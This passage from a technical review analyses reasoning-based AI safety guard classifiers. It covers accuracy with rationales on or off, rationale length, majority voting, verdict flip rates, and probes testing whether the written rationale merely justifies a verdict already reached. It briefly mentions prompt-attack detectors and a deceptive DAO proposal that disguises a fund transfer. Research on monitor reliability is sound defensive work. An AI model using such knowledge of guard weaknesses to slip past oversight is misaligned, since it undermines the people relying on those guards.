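| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 36.1 | 24.1 | 33.0 |

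The ensemble avoids most of the damage that reasoning does to recall, but its recall is still half a point lower on average than the same models reach without reasoning, and it still has to generate the rationale. Its accuracy is 0.9 points higher than without reasoning when the 1B model is left out. An operator who cares mainly about keeping false alarms rare gains little from it on these tests. A guard could also sample several rationales and use the share that end in a harmful verdict as its score, instead of reading one probability after one rationale.

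At a 1% false positive rate, Na reports a gap similar to the one in the Apple results, with a recall of 10.1 for a 1B reasoning guard and 44.8 for the 395-million-parameter label-only encoder. But the two guards also differ in architecture and pretraining, either of which could affect the ranking. Na also trained a label-only guard on the same Llama 1B base as the reasoning guard, which would be a closer comparison, but the paper gives only its F1 and not its recall at 1% false positives.

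### Whether turning the rationale off is a fair test

Comparing a guard's results with the rationale on and off can overstate the benefit of reasoning if the guard was never trained to answer directly. The fine-tuned guard in the Apple study has this problem. In their appendix, Chegini and colleagues list about 127,000 training examples from GuardReasoner's four collections, "each augmented with reasoning", and no examples with labels alone.

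The scores before and after fine-tuning suggest what this did to the model.

| Llama 3 8B | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reasoning on | 77.7 | 80.6 | +2.9 |
| Accuracy, reasoning off | 80.0 | 76.9 | −3.1 |
| Recall at 1%, reasoning on | 29.5 | 13.8 | −15.7 |
| Recall at 1%, reasoning off | 31.8 | 40.0 | +8.2 |

Guard training lowered the model's accuracy without reasoning from 80.0 to 77.0. If it had stayed at 80.0, the apparent benefit of reasoning would be 0.6 points instead of 3.6. Most of that apparent benefit could therefore come from how the researchers trained the guard.

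Without reasoning, the model made more mistakes at the default threshold after fine-tuning than before it. The problem seems to be mainly the threshold, because the model still ranked items about as well overall, with an AUROC of 0.882 before fine-tuning and 0.884 after.

The recall result is harder to dismiss, because the guard's lack of training on direct verdicts should have favored reasoning, yet recall at 1% was almost three times as high with reasoning off. A guard also trained on direct verdicts might have shown a wider gap. NVIDIA's dual-mode guard would be well suited to testing this, but Sreedhar and colleagues report only F1.

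The same concern applies to the three models that reason by default, because the empty thinking section that turns their reasoning off may be unlike their training data. Turning reasoning off changes their accuracy by at most two points, so any handicap appears small. All three still have much higher recall at 1% without reasoning than with it.

### Guards that give the verdict first

A guard can also keep its explanation but give it after the verdict. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a guard from Alibaba. It first outputs a single token for the risk category, such as "dw" for dangerous weapons or "sec" for safe, and then an explanation. The token's probability serves as the confidence score, and an operator can set a separate threshold for each category.

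This design saves compute because the guard can stop after giving its verdict in the first token, and explain it only when a moderator wants the reasons. As in ThinkGuard, the explanation can improve the verdict only through training. The Alibaba team says that learning to justify its labels makes the guard's decisions more robust, but didn't train a version without explanations to check this.

To test the effect of output order, they fine-tuned a guard on two million verdict-first examples, then ran it with the verdict first and with the explanation first. They repeated the test after reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded the guard for a correct safety judgment and a correct category. The averages below weight their eight groups of tests equally.

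| Training | Verdict first | Explanation first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.3 | 78.0 | −1.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 79.7 | 80.2 | +0.5 |

After fine-tuning alone, explaining first lowers the score in all eight groups. *YuFeng-XGuard* suggests that the generated reasoning doesn't consistently support an accurate judgment and may distract from it. But the guard had learned to give the verdict first, so explaining first was the unfamiliar format. This is the reverse of the handicap in the Apple experiment.

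After reinforcement learning, explaining first scores higher than giving the verdict first in six of the eight groups. Most of the average gain comes from multilingual prompts, where explaining first scores 79.3 and giving the verdict first scores 76.5. The average difference across the other seven groups is less than 0.2 points. Reinforcement learning may have taught the guard to reason better, or given it practice at explaining before it classifies. The final YuFeng-XGuard leaves out reinforcement learning and gives its verdict first, because the developers wanted fast decisions.

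These results are consistent with guards doing better in the output format they were trained on, which would explain part of each difference. Apple's guard was trained only on rationale-first outputs, and its accuracy is 3.6 points higher with reasoning. Alibaba's fine-tuned guard was trained only on verdict-first outputs, and its F1 is 1.4 points lower when the explanation comes first. NVIDIA's Llama guard was trained on both formats, and its two modes differ by 0.1 points on standard tests. The studies use different tests and metrics, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

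### Prompting a general-purpose model to reason

Testing a general-purpose model with no guard training avoids the problem of a format learned in that training, and the evaluator changes only the instructions or a reasoning setting. Liu and colleagues tested a step-by-step instruction, which raised GPT-4o's average F1 by 4.9 points but GPT-4's by only 0.3.

Reasoning raises GPT-4o's F1 from 65.1 to 86.9 on XSTest responses and from 62.3 to 76.8 on OpenAI Moderation, both of which contain many harmless items. Its scores hardly change on two tests made up entirely of harmful prompts, going from 82.3 to 82.0 on HarmBench and from 98.5 to 99.0 on SimpleSafetyTests. Reasoning therefore seems to help GPT-4o mainly by reducing false alarms.

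That could mean better judgment, or only that GPT-4o declined fewer requests, since each harmless message it declined to classify counted as a false alarm. Liu and colleagues report the rate of declined requests for each model (37% for GPT-4o and 25% for GPT-4) but not for each prompt, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

The Apple study avoids this problem by forcing models to give a verdict. None of its general-purpose models with seven billion parameters or more gained over 2.5 points of accuracy from reasoning, and Llama 3 8B lost 2.3. Accuracy and F1 aren't interchangeable, but these results give some reason to doubt that GPT-4o's 4.9-point gain comes entirely from better judgment.

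Results on related tasks are mixed. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compares how well Gemini, Claude and GPT models detect prompts that try to attack an AI system. Every model had a higher F1 with thinking off. However, the experiment limited reasoning to 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude and to a low effort setting for GPT, and it used a fixed threshold of 0.5. It therefore doesn't show how longer reasoning or a different threshold would change the result.

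*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) finds that language models judge AI outputs more accurately when they reason first. On 6.15% of items in its safety category, the judge is right only with thinking, and on 2.70% it is right only without it. Thinking therefore gives a net gain of 3.45 points, although it makes some correct judgments wrong. In the category that tests reasoning, the net gain is 14.86 points, more than four times as large.

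Reasoning has the largest effect when a prompted model has to apply unfamiliar rules. The Alibaba team tested Qwen3 models on its own two custom-policy benchmarks. One adds a rule for an online shop, such as a ban on certain goods, and the other widens or narrows an existing category. The scores below are F1.

| Model | New shop rule | Changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 49 | 7 |
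| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 92 | 71 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking off | 81 | 66 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking on | 95 | 77 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B, verdict first | 91 | 75 |

With thinking off, Qwen3 8B catches only 32% of violations of the shop rule and 4% of violations of the changed categories. On the changed categories, Qwen3 32B catches 95% of violations, but half of its flags are wrong. A better threshold might fix some of these errors, but *YuFeng-XGuard* reports no AUROC or recall at a fixed false positive rate for these models.

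YuFeng-XGuard has the same architecture as Qwen3 8B and writes nothing before its verdict, but it comes close to Qwen3 8B's thinking mode on the shop rule and beats it on changed categories. Its training data included examples with rules that add, widen or narrow a category, and in many of these examples the correct label changes with the rule. This suggests that training on changing rules can replace much of the reasoning that a prompted model needs. But the Alibaba team designed both the training data and the tests around the same kinds of rule change, so the guard may do less well on policies written by someone else.

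## How accuracy changes with the length of the reasoning

If writing a rationale helps a guard, a longer rationale might help more. Some researchers test this by controlling the length, either by training guards on shorter rationales or by changing a reasoning setting. Others let the length vary naturally and check whether a guard's longer rationales end in correct verdicts more often. Such correlations are weaker evidence because harder inputs tend to lead to longer rationales, so a guard's long rationales could end in more mistakes even if the extra text helps.

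### Training on shorter rationales

Sreedhar and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on reasoning length. The rationales DeepSeek-R1 wrote for their training data average 15 sentences. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one to a fixed number of sentences, from one to ten, and checked that rationales with more sentences also had more words. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each version of the data.

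The guard with one-sentence rationales (about 15 tokens on average) and the guard with full rationales (about 300) both average 84.1 F1 on standard tests. The paper plots results for the lengths in between but gives exact scores only for these two. It also repeats the comparison using Aegis 2.0 as the training data, and again using Gemma 3 4B as the base model.

| Base model and training data | Tests | Labels only | One sentence | Full rationale |
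|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, WildGuard | Standard | 83.2 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Llama 8B, WildGuard | DynaGuardrail | 87.1 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Llama 8B, WildGuard | CoSA | 81.8 | 83.7 | 88.2 |
| Llama 8B, Aegis 2.0 | Standard | – | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| Llama 8B, Aegis 2.0 | DynaGuardrail | – | 87.7 | 87.2 |
| Llama 8B, Aegis 2.0 | CoSA | – | 81.0 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4B, WildGuard | Standard | 80.7 | 83.2 | 83.0 |
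| Gemma 4B, WildGuard | DynaGuardrail | 84.4 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 4B, WildGuard | CoSA | 81.8 | 81.9 | 83.7 |

On standard tests, shortening the rationales changes the average score by −1.0 to +0.2 points. Each guard comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Full rationales score higher than one-sentence rationales on CoSA in all three comparisons. For the Llama guard trained on WildGuard, CoSA accounts for the whole drop in the custom-policy average, from 87.8 with full rationales to 85.4 with one sentence. CoSA is small, though, and by the earlier estimate a 4.5-point difference on it is only seven or eight verdicts. On DynaGuardrail, one-sentence rationales score as well as full ones or better. Gemma's custom-policy average therefore rises slightly with shorter rationales, from 83.4 to 84.0, although the paper's text describes a small drop.

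More relevant training data can recover some of the accuracy lost by shortening the reasoning. Adding the 1,080 dialogues about staying on topic raised the one-sentence guard's custom-policy average from 85.4 to 87.6, almost as high as the full-length guard trained without them. A full-length guard trained with the dialogues still scored higher, at 89.3.

The two Llama guards also differ on individual standard tests, even though their averages are equal. The next table omits four tests where their scores are within half a point of each other.

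| Test | Labels only | One sentence | Full rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation prompts | 72.4 | 76.9 | 79.3 |
| XSTest responses | 87.9 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| WildGuardTest responses | 77.1 | 75.5 | 78.5 |
| JailbreakBench responses | 86.1 | 87.4 | 85.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 responses | 81.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

Two of these differences also appear with Gemma. Shortening the rationales lowers its score on OpenAI Moderation by 2.9 points and raises its score on Aegis 2.0 responses by 3.4.

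### What the one-sentence result means

Reasoning length matters little on standard tests, and there are two possible explanations. Moderation may need so little reasoning that one sentence is enough. Or the benefit may come from training on rationales, in which case the text the guard writes before its verdict hardly matters. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the guards trained on shorter rationales also write shorter ones.

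The dual-mode results favor the explanation that reasoning improves accuracy through training. The dual-mode Llama guard scored about the same on standard tests with its rationale on and off, so cutting the rationale from 300 tokens to 15 should also make little difference. If so, the benefit of training can't depend much on the rationale's length, because the one-sentence guard also trained on far less text. A single sentence may be enough to name the kind of harm, which the bare label leaves out.

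The individual Llama scores suggest that shortening the rationales had two effects that roughly cancel out. On OpenAI Moderation, the dual-mode guard was trained on full rationales and scored 79.6 without writing one, so the one-sentence guard's lower score of 76.9 is more likely to come from its shorter training text than from its shorter output. On Aegis 2.0 responses, the dual-mode guard lost 5.5 points when it wrote a rationale, so a shorter output may have prevented most of that loss. The Gemma scores fit this explanation less well, because the dual-mode guard scored higher on OpenAI Moderation when it wrote a rationale, and writing one did not lower its score on Aegis 2.0 responses.

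An effect of length would also be hard to detect on the standard tests. Full rationales raised the Llama guard's score there by only 0.9 points, so even losing the entire gain would make little difference. The effect is easier to see on CoSA, where full rationales raised the score by 6.4 points and one-sentence rationales raised it by only 1.9.

Even if the guard needs only one sentence of reasoning, the teacher may need to write more. DeepSeek-R1 wrote each one-sentence rationale by condensing a full one. A teacher that wrote only one sentence from the start might choose a less useful sentence.

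A cleaner experiment would train one guard on rationales of several lengths, with a marker for the length in the prompt, as dual-mode training does for its two modes. Changing the marker would then change the output length while the weights stayed the same.

### Controlling length through rewards

Developers who train guards with reinforcement learning can control length through the reward. Liu et al. did this for GuardReasoner-VL, their guard for text and images, and released a shorter-writing variant called Eco. Both versions use the reward

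$$r = \frac{r_{\text{safety}} - 1}{\min(\ell, \beta)^2}.$$

Here $r_{\text{safety}}$ is 1 if the verdicts on the prompt and the response are both right, 0.5 if one is right, and 0 if neither is right or the format is wrong. The rationale's length, $\ell$, ranges from 0 to 1. A fully correct output gets zero reward at any length, while a wrong output gets a penalty that shrinks as the rationale grows, until $\ell$ reaches the cutoff $\beta$.

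The standard guard has $\beta = 1$ and Eco has $\beta = 1/6$. If both verdicts are wrong and $\ell$ is 1/6, the reward is −36 for either guard. Doubling the length raises the reward to −9 for the standard guard but leaves it at −36 for Eco, so Eco is not rewarded for writing more.

During training, the standard 7B guard wrote longer outputs and earned higher rewards. This doesn't show that length improved its verdicts, because the formula gives a wrong answer a higher reward for being longer. The F1 scores are better evidence:

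| | 3B standard | 3B Eco | 7B standard | 7B Eco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 213 | 187 | 208 | 180 |
| Text prompts | 78.77 | 78.43 | 79.88 | 79.82 |
| Image-only prompts | 70.93 | 66.79 | 70.84 | 64.84 |
| Text-and-image prompts | 86.47 | 85.82 | 85.60 | 85.26 |
| Text responses | 78.83 | 79.31 | 79.42 | 79.51 |
| Text-and-image responses | 71.19 | 72.01 | 73.22 | 70.81 |
| Overall F1 | 77.65 | 77.27 | 78.33 | 77.22 |

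Eco generates 12% to 14% fewer tokens and scores 0.4 points lower overall at 3B and 1.1 lower at 7B. On text, its scores change by less than half a point in either direction. Most of the loss comes from image-only prompts, where it scores 4.1 points lower at 3B and 6.0 lower at 7B. A guard may benefit from describing a picture before judging it, but the difference could also come from separate training runs. A cut of about 14% is also a much weaker test of the effect of length than NVIDIA's cut of 95%.

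*Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) instead gives the guard a target length. If $L$ is the rationale's length and $L_{\text{best}}$ the target, the length part of the reward is

$$\sin\left(\frac{\pi L}{2L_{\text{best}}}\right),$$

which is highest when $L = L_{\text{best}}$ and falls to zero at twice that length. Another part of the reward penalizes repeated three-word sequences, so that the guard can't reach the target by padding. The developers choose the target in advance, so a stable length after training doesn't show that the target was the best one.

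Length can also change as a side effect of training. Yu and colleagues trained three versions of ProGuard. The two described earlier average 52 and 114 thinking tokens, and the third, which started from a model already trained to reason, averages 66. None of the three was best on all five evaluation tasks. Because the versions also differ in their earlier training, this comparison can't isolate the effect of length, but it gives no sign that the longest rationales improved accuracy enough to justify the extra tokens.

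*RealGuard* shortens the reasoning the most. At 8B, it replaces about 269 rationale tokens with an average of 1.6 latent steps, and average F1 rises from 83.95 for GuardReasoner to 84.91. The 1B and 3B versions gain 1.2 and 1.8 points. These results show that a guard can stop writing rationales without losing accuracy. However, each RealGuard model starts from a finished GuardReasoner model and gets further training, which could account for the gain, so the results don't show that shorter reasoning itself improves accuracy.

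### Correlations between length and correctness

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.03 between reasoning length and correctness for GuardReasoner-VL 3B, which wrote about 238 tokens per verdict in that study. Length therefore accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in correctness.

Na takes this as a sign that the tokens make little difference to the verdict, and treats a label-only guard as the limiting case of a rationale with zero length. But a correlation near zero can hide a real effect. Suppose that correctness $C$ depends on length $L$ and difficulty $D$:

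$$C = aL - bD + \text{noise}.$$

If the noise is unrelated to length, the covariance between length and correctness is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(L, C) = a\operatorname{Var}(L) - b\operatorname{Cov}(L, D).$$

If harder inputs lead to longer rationales, the second term lowers the correlation. It could cancel a real benefit from length, leaving the correlation at zero even though $a$ is positive. The correlation would also be zero if length had no effect and wasn't related to difficulty.

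GuardReasoner-VL's training makes this problem more likely, because its reward encourages longer rationales when the guard is wrong. If the guard learned to recognize inputs it tends to get wrong, it would write more on them. The correlation also covers only the lengths the guard normally writes, so extending it to zero length is an extrapolation. Na notes that these measurements are not a controlled ablation.

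Studies of other tasks show the same confounding. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.34 at low reasoning effort and 0.30 at high effort. In *ThinknCheck* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model that checks whether evidence supports a claim was more accurate with medium-length rationales than with very short or very long ones. The paper says that length isn't the cause, because longer rationales go with harder claims, but still concludes that concise reasoning is the most reliable at this model size. The data can't support that conclusion without an experiment that sets the rationale length.

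Length might not matter if a guard fixes its verdict before it writes its rationale. In an earlier study of text guards, Na recorded a reasoning guard's internal state at an early, a middle and a late point in its rationale, and used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those states, to estimate the guard's verdict at each point. The probe's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end, which Na interprets as a sign that the verdict was fixed before the rationale. But an average can stay flat while individual cases move in opposite directions. Chegini and colleagues found that for harmless items their guard wrongly flagged, the probability of "Unsafe" rose as the rationale continued.

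### Adjustable reasoning effort

Some models let an operator choose how much reasoning to use without retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models have three effort settings, with medium as the default. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that higher effort lets the guard consider more factors and interactions between rules, and recommends low effort to limit reasoning time. It gives no accuracy figures for any setting.

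OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the source of the gpt-oss-safeguard scores given earlier, breaks down results by reasoning effort only for MMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge. The 20b model scores 72.2, 75.6 and 76.8 at low, medium and high effort. OpenAI warns that this test doesn't directly measure how well the models classify content under a policy.

Independent figures appear in *AdaGuard*, which tests a model called SafeGuard-20b, apparently gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, at all three settings.

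| Effort | Output tokens | Average of five public tests | AdaGuard's own policy test | All six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 199 | 91.2 | 86.7 | 90.5 |
| Medium | 570 | 90.6 | 86.6 | 90.0 |
| High | 1,600 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 82.0 |

Going from low to medium effort almost triples the output and slightly lowers the average score. The extra reasoning doesn't help on the policy test either, which seems to conflict with NVIDIA's CoSA result. But the output at low effort is already about 200 tokens, far longer than the one-sentence reasoning of NVIDIA's guard. Both results could hold if reasoning about an unfamiliar policy takes more than a sentence but no more than a few hundred tokens.

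High effort lowers the score on every test by 4 to 10 points compared with medium. Longer reasoning may lead the guard to change correct verdicts to incorrect ones. The drop could also come from the evaluation, if a token limit cut off some outputs before the verdict and these were counted as errors. OpenAI's guide advises operators to leave plenty of room for output tokens and ideally not to cap them. Reporting the share of outputs without a usable verdict at each effort setting would help separate these explanations.

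More reasoning effort can help closely related models on harder tasks, but its value depends on the model as well as the task. In the abductive reasoning study, high effort raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the hardest third of the problems from 53.8% to 69.2% but gave no such advantage on the easiest. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), gpt-oss-120b's agreement with the reference grades rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at the highest setting. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 0.84 on 200 proofs while its reasoning grew from about 2,400 tokens to 10,400.

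Reasoning doesn't always help, even when the content rules are difficult. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark with overlapping violations and changing rules, reports that turning on thinking lowered the scores of both GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.1.

If only some inputs need reasoning, a guard could save tokens by reasoning only on those. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard that gives a quick verdict and can then reason before giving a final answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the guard may use its reasoning only to justify the quick verdict. The developers therefore add reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer and excludes the first verdict token from the update, so that the guard can learn to correct its first judgment.

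## Majority voting over sampled rationales, and how often the verdict changes

A guard can write several separate rationales instead of one longer one. In majority voting, or self-consistency, the operator runs the guard a few times on the same input, with some randomness in the sampling, and takes the most common verdict. Repeated sampling also gives evidence of how much the verdict depends on the particular rationale. It depends little if different rationales for the same input keep leading to the same verdict.

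### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a guard gives the right verdict on a particular input with probability $p$ each time it writes a new rationale. With an odd number $n$ of independent samples, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

| Chance that one sample is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
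| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.267 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

A majority vote over five sampled rationales raises a 0.6 chance of a correct verdict to 0.683, but lowers a 0.4 chance to 0.317. Voting reduces random variation by favoring the verdict the guard is most likely to give, whether or not it is correct.

The benefit of voting over a whole test therefore depends on how $p$ varies between inputs. For example, two guards might each be right 80% of the time. If the first has a 0.8 chance of being right on every input, five votes raise its accuracy to 94%. If the second is always right on 80% of inputs and always wrong on the rest, voting doesn't change its accuracy, because more samples repeat the same errors.

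Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, sampled nine answers to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but was outvoted on 6.6% of problems. Li and Long conclude that agreement between samples shows stability, and that measuring accuracy requires labeled examples.

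Safety judges can also be consistently wrong. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request. A judge model labeled the agent's behavior unsafe under the original policy and again in three reruns, so a majority vote over those four runs would have given the wrong verdict. The judge changed its verdict to safe when the researchers moved an exception that was irrelevant to the case to the front of the policy.

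### The most that voting can change

A voted verdict can differ from a single verdict by correcting an error or by introducing one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, write this as

$$A_{\text{vote}} = A_{\text{single}} + h - r,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $h$ is the share of inputs on which voting turns a wrong answer right, and $r$ is the share on which it turns a right answer wrong. They tested models of up to one billion parameters on mathematics, comparing five votes with the single answer each model gives when sampling is off. Voting corrected 4% to 12.5% of answers and spoiled 3% to 10.5%. The net effect ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.

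When a guard chooses between harmful and harmless, every verdict that voting changes either corrects an error or introduces one. On a mathematics problem with many possible wrong answers, voting can also replace one wrong answer with another. If voting changes a share $c$ of the guard's verdicts, then $h + r = c$, and accuracy can't rise or fall by more than $c$.

In his study of text guards, Na resampled a reasoning guard's rationales and found that a majority vote changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs. Voting could have moved that guard's accuracy by at most 5.08 points in either direction. Na doesn't report the number of samples, the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), or how many of the changes were corrections. If two thirds were corrections, accuracy would rise by about 1.7 points, a small gain but about as large as the gains from rationales in the better-controlled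 same-base comparisons.

The limit applies to accuracy, but F1 can change much more when harmful content is rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the guard caught 80 of 100 harmful messages and raised 40 false alarms, for an accuracy of 94% and an F1 of 72.7. Suppose voting changed 50 verdicts (5%), removing all 40 false alarms and catching 10 more harmful messages. Accuracy would rise by 5 points to 99%, but F1 would rise by 22 points to 94.7. Real changes would be less favorable, but a low rate of changed verdicts doesn't by itself mean that voting has little effect on F1.

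### Why published flip rates differ

Researchers measure verdict stability in several ways, which can give very different results for the same guard. For example, a guard might label an input harmful in 90% of samples.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| One verdict differs from the usual verdict | 10% |
| Two verdicts differ from each other | 18% |
| Four verdicts are not all the same | 34% |
| Twenty verdicts are not all the same | 88% |

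In a study of image-and-text guards, Na drew five rationales per input from GuardReasoner-VL 3B at a moderate temperature and compared their verdicts in pairs. The flip rate, which is the chance that two verdicts on the same input differ, was 2.5% for text inputs and 7.8% for image inputs.

If the guard labels an input harmful with probability $q$, two verdicts on that input differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is one to two times the chance that a single verdict differs from the more common one. A separate vote changes a single verdict at a rate within the same limits. For this guard, voting should therefore change 1.25% to 2.5% of verdicts on text and 3.9% to 7.8% on images.

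To find hard examples, Sreedhar and colleagues sampled a trained reasoning guard four times on each WildGuard training example. The guard was right all four times on 85% of them. The other 15% include examples it got wrong every time, where the verdict did not change, so the share with mixed verdicts is at most 15%.

The chance that four verdicts are not all the same is between 1.75 and 2 times the chance that two differ, so the three studies can be put on roughly the same scale.

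| Guard and inputs | What the study measured | Implied chance that two verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B, text | Two verdicts differ: 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B, images | Two verdicts differ: 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Na's text reasoning guard | Voting changes the verdict: 5.08% | 5.1% to 10.2% |
| NVIDIA's guard, training examples | Four verdicts all right: 85% | At most 8.6% |

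The range for Na's text guard assumes that he drew the single verdict separately from the votes. If so, the guard's verdicts are at least twice as variable as those of GuardReasoner-VL on text. The two guards differ in size and training, and perhaps in sampling temperature, so the cause is unclear. NVIDIA's figure may overstate how stable its guard is on new content, since the guard may have trained on many of the examples used to measure it.

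Using more samples and a wider range of settings makes verdicts look less stable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an assistant rather than a guard model, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The model's decision to refuse or comply changed at least once on 32% of the prompts. On more than half of those, a strong majority of the runs still agreed. The 32% figure fell to 27.3% when a different model judged the responses.

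Voting should help most where verdicts vary most, which may be on unfamiliar rules. For NVIDIA's Llama guard, the standard deviation of F1 between repeated samples is 0.2 points on standard tests and 1.3 on custom policies. But much of the variation on custom policies comes from the very small CoSA benchmark.

### Measured voting curves

Flip rates limit what voting can do, but measuring its actual effect requires scoring a guard with different numbers of votes. In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for a guard that protects decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups whose members vote on proposals that software then carries out automatically. An attacker can describe a proposal as routine maintenance when its code transfers the group's funds. The guard, a prompted GPT-4o, receives the description and a record of what the code does in a simulation, and has to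 find a passage in the description that discloses each action. Cai and colleagues ran the guard one, three, five and seven times on each of 144 labeled proposals and took the majority verdict.

| Samples | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2 | 71.9 | 93.2 |
| 3 | 84.3 | 74.1 | 97.7 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 73.5 | 97.7 |
| 7 | 83.5 | 72.9 | 97.7 |

Voting over three samples instead of one raises F1 by 3.1 points, and more samples don't raise it further. The percentages imply that 88 of the 144 proposals were deceptive. If so, going from one sample to three caught four more deceptive proposals and removed two false alarms, while going from three to seven added two false alarms back. The changes in F1 therefore depend on very few verdicts. Cai and colleagues say that voting recovered only two missed proposals, which doesn't match their recall figures.

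Some of the gain from voting may only offset the loss caused by random sampling. In a separate test with a simpler prompt, GPT-4o scored 83.4 at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token, and 79.1 at temperature 1. Voting requires randomness, so the right baseline would be a single run at temperature 0, but the voting table doesn't include one. In another comparison on the same 144 proposals, the guard scores 88.4, higher than in any row of the voting table, so some other difference in setup affects the score more than the number of votes does.

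The DAO task also differs from ordinary moderation in that the guard has to check several actions against a document. It can overlook something at each check, and voting can average out these errors. There seems to be no published voting curve for a guard on the standard safety benchmarks. *Verdict* (2025), which presents a software library for building judges out of several model calls, reports strong results on safety moderation. But its judges combine verification, debate and pooled outputs, so those results don't isolate the effect of voting.

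Models that judge how well AI responses follow instructions are a closer comparison. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) uses Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well a judge's ranking of responses matches the reference ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Its two tasks are judging individual constraints and judging the response as a whole.

| Judge and task | Thinking off | One sample, thinking on | Three votes, thinking on |
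|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, constraints | 0.253 | 0.285 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3 32B, overall | 0.106 | 0.129 | 0.147 |
| GLM-4.6, constraints | 0.284 | 0.422 | 0.460 |
| GLM-4.6, overall | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.297 |

Majority voting over three samples improves all four results, and the gains level off beyond seven samples. Turning thinking on helps more than voting in three of the four. In the fourth, GLM-4.6's overall judgments, voting adds 0.027 and thinking adds only 0.017. If an evaluation compares a voted reasoning guard with a single run of a label-only guard, part of the gain attributed to reasoning could therefore come from voting.

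### Whether the verdict is settled before the rationale

Na uses the low flip rates to argue that a guard's rationale mostly justifies a verdict the guard has already reached. In his account, the guard has an implicit first verdict $\hat{y}_0$, the answer it would give from the input alone. It then writes a rationale and gives its final verdict $\hat{y}$. Training rewards rationales that agree with the verdict, so the two verdicts should usually match:

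$$\Pr[\hat{y} = \hat{y}_0] \geq 1 - \epsilon.$$

If so, the rationale can correct a wrong first verdict on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. Na uses the 5.08% of verdicts that voting changed to measure $\epsilon$, and concludes that the guard changes its first verdict on only about 5% of inputs.

The measurement doesn't support this conclusion, because every verdict in the vote comes after a rationale. The vote compares these final verdicts only with each other, not with the verdict the model would give before writing a rationale. We'd also expect stable verdicts if the model reliably works out the answer in the rationale. Someone who multiplies two three-digit numbers on paper ten times will get the same result nearly every time, but may be unable to do the multiplication without the paper.

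The rationale could matter a good deal even if $\epsilon$ were only 5%. If the first verdict is wrong on 15% of inputs, correcting a third of those errors changes 5% of all verdicts.

Comparing the same guard with its rationale on and off comes closer to measuring $\epsilon$. As with voting, the share of verdicts that change must be at least as large as the difference in accuracy. The guard that Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned at Apple was 3.6 points more accurate with its rationale, so the rationale changed at least 3.6% of its verdicts. But the guard was never trained to answer directly, so its direct verdict may not match its initial verdict before a rationale. NVIDIA trained its dual-mode guard on both formats, and the guard's average F1 on standard tests is nearly the same in both. Its individual verdicts could still differ between modes, because corrections and new errors can cancel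 out.

Chegini and colleagues count changes in individual verdicts for Llama 3 8B without guard training. With reasoning off, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items. Turning reasoning on corrected 705 of these and added 63 new false alarms, so this model's verdict without reasoning did not determine its verdict with reasoning.

The model's overall accuracy still fell from 80.0% to 77.7% with reasoning on, so it must also have started to miss many harmful items it had caught before. Reasoning seems to have made this model more reluctant to flag both harmful and harmless content. The prompts for the two modes also differ, which could account for some of the changes.

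#### Na's probe and Apple's confidence curves

Na's other evidence is the linear probe described earlier, whose average reading stayed at about 0.67 throughout the rationale. Na trained the probe only on the guard's internal state when it gives its verdict, then applied it to the earlier states.

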